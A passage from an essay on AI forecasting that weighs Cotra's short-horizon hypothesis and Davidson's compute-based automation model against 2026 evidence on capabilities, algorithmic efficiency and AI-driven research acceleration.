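Alexander considers the short-horizon hypothesis ruled out for a different reason. Measurements by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, show that current systems can complete tasks that take a person much longer than seconds. But these measurements don't test Cotra's hypothesis, because her horizon is about feedback during training, and a model that learned from short-horizon feedback might still be able to do long tasks. The compute comparison does test the hypothesis, and it starts to count against the short-horizon network only at about 6× a year.

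The abilities of 2026 models provide a further check. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, wrote working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is more relevant to Davidson's model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes it as finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that research done by AI probably explains most of the increase. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

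In Davidson's central scenario, AI can automate 1% of tasks at about 10³⁰ 2020-FLOP and 20% at 10³². If algorithmic efficiency doubled only every 2.5 years, the 2026 frontier would be almost three orders of magnitude below the 1% level, which is very hard to reconcile with AI having substantially sped up research at a leading lab. If efficiency grew 3× a year, the frontier would be slightly below the 1% level, and at 6× a year it would be between the 1% and 20% levels.

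So either algorithms improved much faster than Davidson assumed or his requirement is too high, and this comparison can't show which. Suppose 2026 models could automate 20% of tasks and full automation takes another 4 OOM. The requirement for full automation would then be 1.6 × 10³¹, 2 × 10³³ or 1.4 × 10³⁵ 2020-FLOP at the three rates of algorithmic progress. All three equal 3 × 10³⁰ 2026-FLOP, so they fit the models' abilities equally well.

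If algorithmic gains grow with scale, a rate measured at small scale would understate how many 2020-FLOP a current frontier run is worth. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which the gain from mixture of experts rises from 1.1× at 10²⁰ FLOP to 4× at 10²⁵.

The 2026-FLOP figure avoids both problems, at least for measuring the distance from current models. With 4 orders of magnitude to go and physical compute growing fourfold a year, full automation would take another 3.7 years if algorithmic efficiency triples every year, or 5.5 years if it doubles every 2.5 years.
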